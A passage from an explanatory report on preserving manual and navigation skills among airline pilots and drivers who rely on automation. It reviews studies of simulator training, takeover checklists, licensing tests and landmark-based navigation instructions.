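- flying without reliable airspeed
- instrument departures and arrivals, including a climb to cruise and a descent to landing
- an engine failure on take-off and an instrument landing approach with an engine out
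- recovery from a bounced landing

This list covers part of what the Air France 447 copilots had lacked. But pilots can fly several of these exercises with the flight director on, and none is specifically about navigating by radio beacon.

The FAA warns that pilots know many of the exercises well, so a good performance may not show their underlying skill. It suggests adding unexpected ones, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without a flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers. It also advises airlines not to judge a visual approach by the final few miles alone, when the aircraft is already set up for landing and the pilot has little left to plan.

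### Recent landings and mixed rosters

US rules also require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days, either in flight or in a suitable simulator. This prevents a pilot from returning to passenger flights after months without touching the controls, but it requires little practice. Three landings with 1.5 to 4 minutes of manual flying each add up to 4.5 to 12 minutes in three months, and the pilot can use the flight director throughout.

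The long-haul pilots in the Airbus study flew less accurately than the short-haul pilots, even though they were landing about 7 to 11 times every 90 days, well above this minimum.

The rule also does little for mental skills, because requiring a number of landings mainly protects aircraft control. In a study of forgetting by Mengelkoch's team, students lost more of their procedural skill than of their aircraft control. According to Casner and colleagues, the team used the study to advise the regulators who set minimum experience requirements.

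Haslbeck and Hörmann suggested that long-haul pilots also fly some short-haul routes. Two months of short-haul flying a year would raise a pilot's annual landings from about 30 to about 58 (2 months × 16.5 landings + 10 months × 2.5 landings). This would mainly exercise approach and landing skills, and pilots would get raw data practice only if they turned off the flight director. No trial has tested whether such a roster improves accuracy, and switching between aircraft types could cause some confusion.

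Very long flights carry extra pilots so the crew can take turns resting. Four pilots who fly one outbound and one return flight together share only two landings. The FAA advises airlines to give these pilots regular time at the controls on ordinary flights, as well as manual flying practice in the simulator.

### Upset recovery training

An upset is an unintended extreme of pitch, bank or speed. In upset training, pilots practise recognising one and making the correct first control movement, which they almost never do on ordinary flights. In 2009, a Colgan Air captain responded to a stall warning by pulling back on the controls instead of lowering the nose, and 50 people died. Kinney sees this as an instinctive reaction to being startled. Poor training can also teach the wrong response, which Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck* calls "negative training".

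US airlines had until early 2019 to start training pilots to recover from fully developed stalls, almost always in simulators. These simulators need a model of how the aircraft behaves in a stall, but the flight data can be hard to get. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* found that engineers could plausibly build such a model from wind tunnel data, computer calculations and expert opinion. If the model is wrong, however, pilots could learn to expect the wrong behavior from their aircraft.

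Aviation Week concludes, with some caveats, that no airline pilot has had an accident through mishandling a stall since 2009. This is encouraging, but such accidents were already rare, and much of that period came before the 2019 deadline. The surprise experiments give a clearer reason to change the training, because pilots who had practised the recovery often failed to use it when the stall was unexpected. Some stalls in training should therefore come without warning.

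### Navigation and diagnosis on cheap trainers

The navigation errors in the 747 simulator came mostly from pilots losing track of the flight, and they can practise keeping track without a moving cockpit. A desktop program could show a VOR needle, a DME distance and a chart, then freeze so that the pilot has to say where the aircraft is and what to do next. In a later exercise, one altimeter could slowly drift, and the pilot would have to decide which reading to trust.

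Some evidence supports low-cost practice. Volz's students kept more of their flight-planning skill when they did the calculations by hand, although they were beginners working at a desk. *Research on Flight Training Optimization with Instrument Failure* cites work by Vitsas and colleagues, who found commercial flight simulator software to be an effective, cheap training aid. Realistic scenery may add little, since instrument flying depends on reading the panel. *Enhancing Pilot ‘Mission’ Projection Through a Virtual Reality Flight Simulator* (2026) starts from the same observation.

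No trial has yet shown that airline pilots who practise on a desktop computer navigate better when a real flight management computer fails. For fault diagnosis, the variety of training probably matters more than the number of sessions, since recurrent training with puzzling instrument readings did not visibly help the 747 pilots.

### Checking the automation

Pilots can also practise mental skills with the autopilot on by estimating the answer before they look at the computer's. Many use a rule of thumb for descents, allowing three miles for every 1,000 feet. To lose 23,000 feet before the Kennedy waypoint, they would expect to start down about 69 miles out. They would then accept a computer figure of 63 miles as reasonable but question one of 36.

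The FAA recommends training pilots in such checks because automated systems are usually right but sometimes wrong. It cites an IATA guide reporting that pilots failed to notice 44% of a sample of errors in entering data or using the automation.

The link between wandering thoughts and navigation errors in the 747 experiment suggests, but does not show, that active checking preserves skill. Looking at the computer's answer is probably not enough, since half of the pilots in the holding-pattern test appeared to do that and still missed a mistake. A pilot who first makes an independent estimate can compare the display with it.

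### Practising the loss of satellite navigation

A drill for GNSS loss can exercise different skills, depending on what the instructor takes away. If only the satellite signal fails, the crew practise recognising the problem, choosing other navigation sources and telling the controller. To make them navigate unaided, the instructor has to remove the computer's map too and have them fly from beacon to beacon.

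No published trial seems to have tested these drills. Landman's experiment is the best guide to their design, and it suggests varying the failure and not announcing it. In one session, the position could jump 60 miles, which is easy to spot. In another, it could drift slowly while everything else looked normal, so that the crew would find the error only by comparing the map with a beacon. In a third, the cause could be a faulty receiver on the crew's own aircraft rather than interference.

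If every terrain warning in the simulator turned out to be false, crews could learn to hesitate at a real one. The drill should therefore include warnings triggered by high ground as well as false alarms, and give crews practice at working out their position before any warning sounds.

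## Training and navigation design for drivers

An airline can send its pilots to a simulator and take away the satellite signal without warning, but most licensed drivers have no recurrent training, simulator checks or employer who monitors their skill. Experiments show that short courses can teach drivers the limits of assisted driving and can make them look up sooner before a takeover. There is much less evidence that the courses improve driving or that the gains last.

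### Learning by trial and error

Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025) point out in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* that adults in the United States rarely have to attend driving classes unless they have committed traffic offences. Most drivers learn about assisted driving by using it. In one survey they cite, fewer than half of early owners had consulted the manual. In another study, over 75% of participants had received some instruction at a dealership, but less than 17% described it as formal. Dealer instruction also doesn't reach many people who buy used cars privately or borrow a car.

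Trial and error is a poor way to learn the dangerous limits of these systems because drivers seldom encounter them. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Beggiato and colleagues on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a gap to the car ahead. In that research, drivers tended to forget limits they had not encountered on the road.

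Carney, Gaspar and Horrey (2022), in *Longer-term exposure vs training*, found that some drivers understood adaptive cruise control better after six months of use, but not as well as a group given a short, thorough introduction. AAA's *When It Comes to New Vehicle Technology, Practice Doesn't Make Perfect* (2022) also reports that a small group of overconfident drivers emerged.

Experiencing the rare limits of a driver assistance system in a simulator seems to help drivers. In an experiment by Pradhan and colleagues, described by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), people made four simulator drives about a week apart. One group encountered only the system's routine limits, while the other also encountered rare ones. The second group understood the system better by the end, according to ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS*.

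Drivers also have to be willing to take a course. Greatbatch and colleagues lent people a Ford Mustang Mach-E for a 107-mile drive and left training materials in the car without telling them to use any. Half could watch a video while parked, and half could play short interactive lessons at set points on the route. More than 80% of those offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and they were more likely to report using these than the video or a printed flip-book. But the researchers did not test whether the lessons worked, and they had chosen a quiet route and safe places for each lesson, which a carmaker could not do for every journey.

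### Teaching drivers what the car cannot do

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of teaching 36 middle-aged and older drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping assistance. Twelve read owners' manuals, twelve studied an illustrated summary on a tablet, and twelve faced eight difficult situations in a simulator, such as fog, faded lane markings and a stationary vehicle ahead. All took the same quiz before training, immediately afterwards and about a week later.

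The table gives scores on the multiple-choice questions for middle-aged women, estimated from the researchers' statistical model. Age and sex made no significant difference.

| Training | Before | Straight after | About a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' manuals | 17% | 66% | 63% |
| Tablet | 16% | 83% | 76% |
| Simulator | 24% | 64% | 66% |

A week after training, all three groups remembered most of what they had learned. The tablet group improved more than the manual group, but the difference was only just significant straight after training and no longer significant a week later. The final quiz came after a drive of about 37 minutes with the real systems, which may have refreshed people's memories.

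On that drive, the tablet group switched on each system about 1.4 times as often as the manual group. Switching a system on more often is not in itself safer, although the researchers regard it that way. They did not measure how well the drivers took back control.

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) ran two experiments with 60 drivers each in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding*. The results suggest that knowing the limits may not be enough. Every type of training improved knowledge. In the first experiment, which varied the content, feedback on answers helped most. In the second, lessons in a real car worked better than videos.

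The drivers then used a simulator that included situations the assistance could not handle reliably. No type of training led to significantly better decisions about when to switch the assistance off. Some groups reacted faster or steered better in particular comparisons, but the results were inconsistent. Since every group had some training, the experiments can't show how untrained drivers would have done.

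This fits the Volvo test-track experiments, in which training about objects in the road did not prevent the crashes.

Teaching drivers their own responsibilities may work better than teaching them the system's limits. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2024) compared these two kinds of training with no training. In a simulator, when nothing hinted at trouble ahead, the responsibility group made fewer glances of three seconds or more at a distracting task than either of the other groups. Drivers taught the limits took over more slowly than either of the other groups. They may have spent time working out whether a limit applied, though the experiment does not establish that explanation.

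### Rehearsing the takeover

A checklist is the remedy that most resembles pilot training. Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, devised one called CHAT, for "check, assess, takeover". Drivers check themselves, their mirrors and their blind spot, then assess the road and their next step before taking the controls.

The researchers tested it on 24 people in a simulator with conditional automation. One group took a narrated, interactive course on the checklist and the driver's role, while the other read a user manual. The car drove itself for about ten minutes, then gave the driver 60 seconds' notice to take over.

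| Result | Checklist course | User manual |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks per driver | 47 | 17 |
| Drivers who noticed a car following too closely | 10 of 11 | 3 |
| Time from the notice to first looking at the road | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Time from the notice to putting the other task away | 9.1 s | 32.5 s |
| Time spent preparing to change lanes | 4.3 s | 2.3 s |

The course told people to check their mirrors, so the first row partly measures whether they followed instructions. Noticing the other car is a better sign that the checks were useful. However, the two groups did not differ in how well they drove after taking over.

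A full minute's notice also gives drivers time to work through a checklist. Drivers in takeover experiments usually act after about 2.7 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues, and an emergency may leave no time for the checklist's three stages.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, tested shorter warnings of 6 and 10 seconds. They divided 48 new drivers in China into three equal groups. The first learned only the basics of using the system. The second also had lessons on crashes, distraction and the driver's legal responsibility. The third had the same lessons as the second, then rehearsed four takeovers and received feedback on speed and accuracy after each.

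In the test, the drivers did sums or a memory task on a screen until the car asked them to take over. Both groups with the extra lessons responded about 0.8 seconds sooner than the basic group. At the road's speed limit of 120 km/h, a car travels about 27 metres in that time. Rehearsal did not shorten the response time any more. The drivers who had rehearsed stayed about 11 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane than the basic group, but were not significantly better than those who had only the lessons.

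The trained drivers may have responded sooner because they were already watching the road. Before the request, the share of time spent looking at the task screen was 23 percentage points lower among drivers who had rehearsed than in the basic group, and 15 points lower among those who had only lessons. Watching the road more is safer, but it gives up some of the freedom that conditional automation is supposed to offer.

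Both experiments tested people on the day they were trained, so neither shows whether the gains last. In an earlier study by the Nottingham researchers, drivers generally controlled the car better after a takeover as a week of simulated commuting went on, but they put less effort into finding out what was happening around them. The benefits of a single lesson might also fade after many uneventful journeys.

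### What licensing bodies teach and test

There is no widely agreed standard for training people to use driving automation, although Wang and colleagues list several official efforts. In 2025, China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines requiring carmakers to train users of assisted driving and conditional automation. The association of North American licensing authorities recommends that driver education cover what the systems can do, how to switch them on and off, and the risks of relying on them too much. Britain's transport department has suggested demonstrations at the point of sale, lessons in the car and online courses. These measures mostly concern a driver's first encounter with the technology, whereas airlines keep training pilots throughout their careers.

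The Dutch licensing authority has begun to consider what a test of drivers' use of conditional automation should contain. In a study by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, eight of the authority's senior assessors rode through real traffic jams in a car that seemed to drive itself but had a hidden human driver. The assessors sat in the back at a dummy steering wheel, pressed buttons to take over and described their thoughts aloud.

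The assessors were free to stop watching the road, but they generally kept watching, tried to understand why the car had requested a takeover, and sometimes took over early to keep traffic moving. The researchers concluded that a test should cover anticipation and supervision as well as the response to a takeover request. Because the study observed eight experts on a short ride, it is a useful guide to what examiners value, but not to how ordinary drivers behave after months of use. The assessors also never steered the car, so the study did not measure how well they would have handled it.

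Since December 2017, most candidates in the British driving test have had to follow a sat nav for part of the drive, while the rest follow road signs. Candidates do not lose marks for taking a wrong turning if they do it safely. The test therefore checks whether people can drive safely while following a device, but not whether they could plan a route or find their way if the device failed.

### Directions that help drivers learn the way

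A navigation device could give drivers some navigation practice without a course by using landmarks in its instructions. An instruction to turn right at the bookshop gives drivers something to notice and remember at the junction, which the usual "turn right in 200 metres" does not.

Gramann and colleagues (2017), in *Modified Navigation Instructions for Spatial Navigation Assistance Systems*, compared ordinary spoken directions with two versions that drew attention to landmarks at the turns. One added information that made the landmark stand out, and the other linked it to one of the driver's interests. People followed the directions in a driving simulator and later had to find their way without them. Those who had heard about the landmarks made fewer navigation errors, even though nobody had asked them to learn the route.

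The extra information did not seem to make driving harder. All three groups rated their workload about the same, and they controlled their speed and lane position equally well. But a driver can hold the lane steadily and still be slow to spot a pedestrian. To rule out a safety risk, researchers would also need to measure where drivers look and how quickly they respond to hazards, preferably on real roads.

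Drivers who are shown a landmark at each turn may still learn little more than a better list of turns. Distant landmarks could help them build a cognitive map, because they show direction from many streets. *Using virtual global landmark to improve incidental spatial learning* (Liu, Singh and Lin, 2022) tested a display that kept the outlines of distant landmarks constantly in view. The 55 participants explored a virtual environment and then drew maps of it, which were significantly better when they had used the display. However, they were not driving, and outlines on a windscreen could distract a driver or hide something on the road.

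Both experiments show that people can learn more about a place while using a navigation aid, but neither shows that they become better at finding their way somewhere new.

### Whether drivers need to navigate unaided

Most drivers have good reason not to worry about this skill. Phones and sat navs rarely fail, and a lost driver can usually stop and ask for directions, which a pilot in cloud cannot do. Practising without guidance can also take attention away from traffic, for example when a driver is searching for a street name. In Gramann's experiment, people found driving more demanding once the directions stopped.

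Older drivers may lose the most if they stop using navigation devices. Morrissey and colleagues note that people with a poor sense of direction are more likely to cut down on driving, and they recommend the devices to older drivers for this reason. Many device users in their survey still got practice navigating without one. About 34% used the device rarely, 54% used it on some journeys, and only 2% used it every time they drove.

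Serious failures do happen, but unaided navigation would not have solved all of them. In February 2024, a fault at AT&T disrupted mobile service across the United States for about twelve hours. A phone's satellite receiver works without a mobile network, so drivers who had downloaded maps could still use them. For the others, the easiest remedy would have been to download maps in advance.

Evacuations are a stronger reason for drivers to learn local roads. During the wildfires around Los Angeles in December 2017, police asked drivers to avoid navigation apps because they were sending people down empty streets in neighbourhoods that were on fire. Drivers who knew the area could have chosen another way out more easily, but they would still have needed warnings and road closures to know where the fire was.

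For emergency crews, a wrong turn can delay treatment. In 2006, a London ambulance crew on a short transfer between two hospitals followed a faulty sat nav for about 200 miles, to the Manchester area. Even without memorising the route, the crew could have caught the mistake with a rough idea of the direction and journey time, much like the pilot's mental estimate of when to start a descent.

London's black-cab drivers still have to memorise the city's streets to get a licence, and this knowledge lets them change route without waiting for a navigation device. Learning the streets takes years, so it would make little sense to require it of someone who drives to work. Ordinary drivers could instead look at the whole route before setting off and note the general direction, the main roads and the expected time. No trial seems to have tested whether this habit preserves navigation skill, but it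 would at least help drivers notice when the device is badly wrong.
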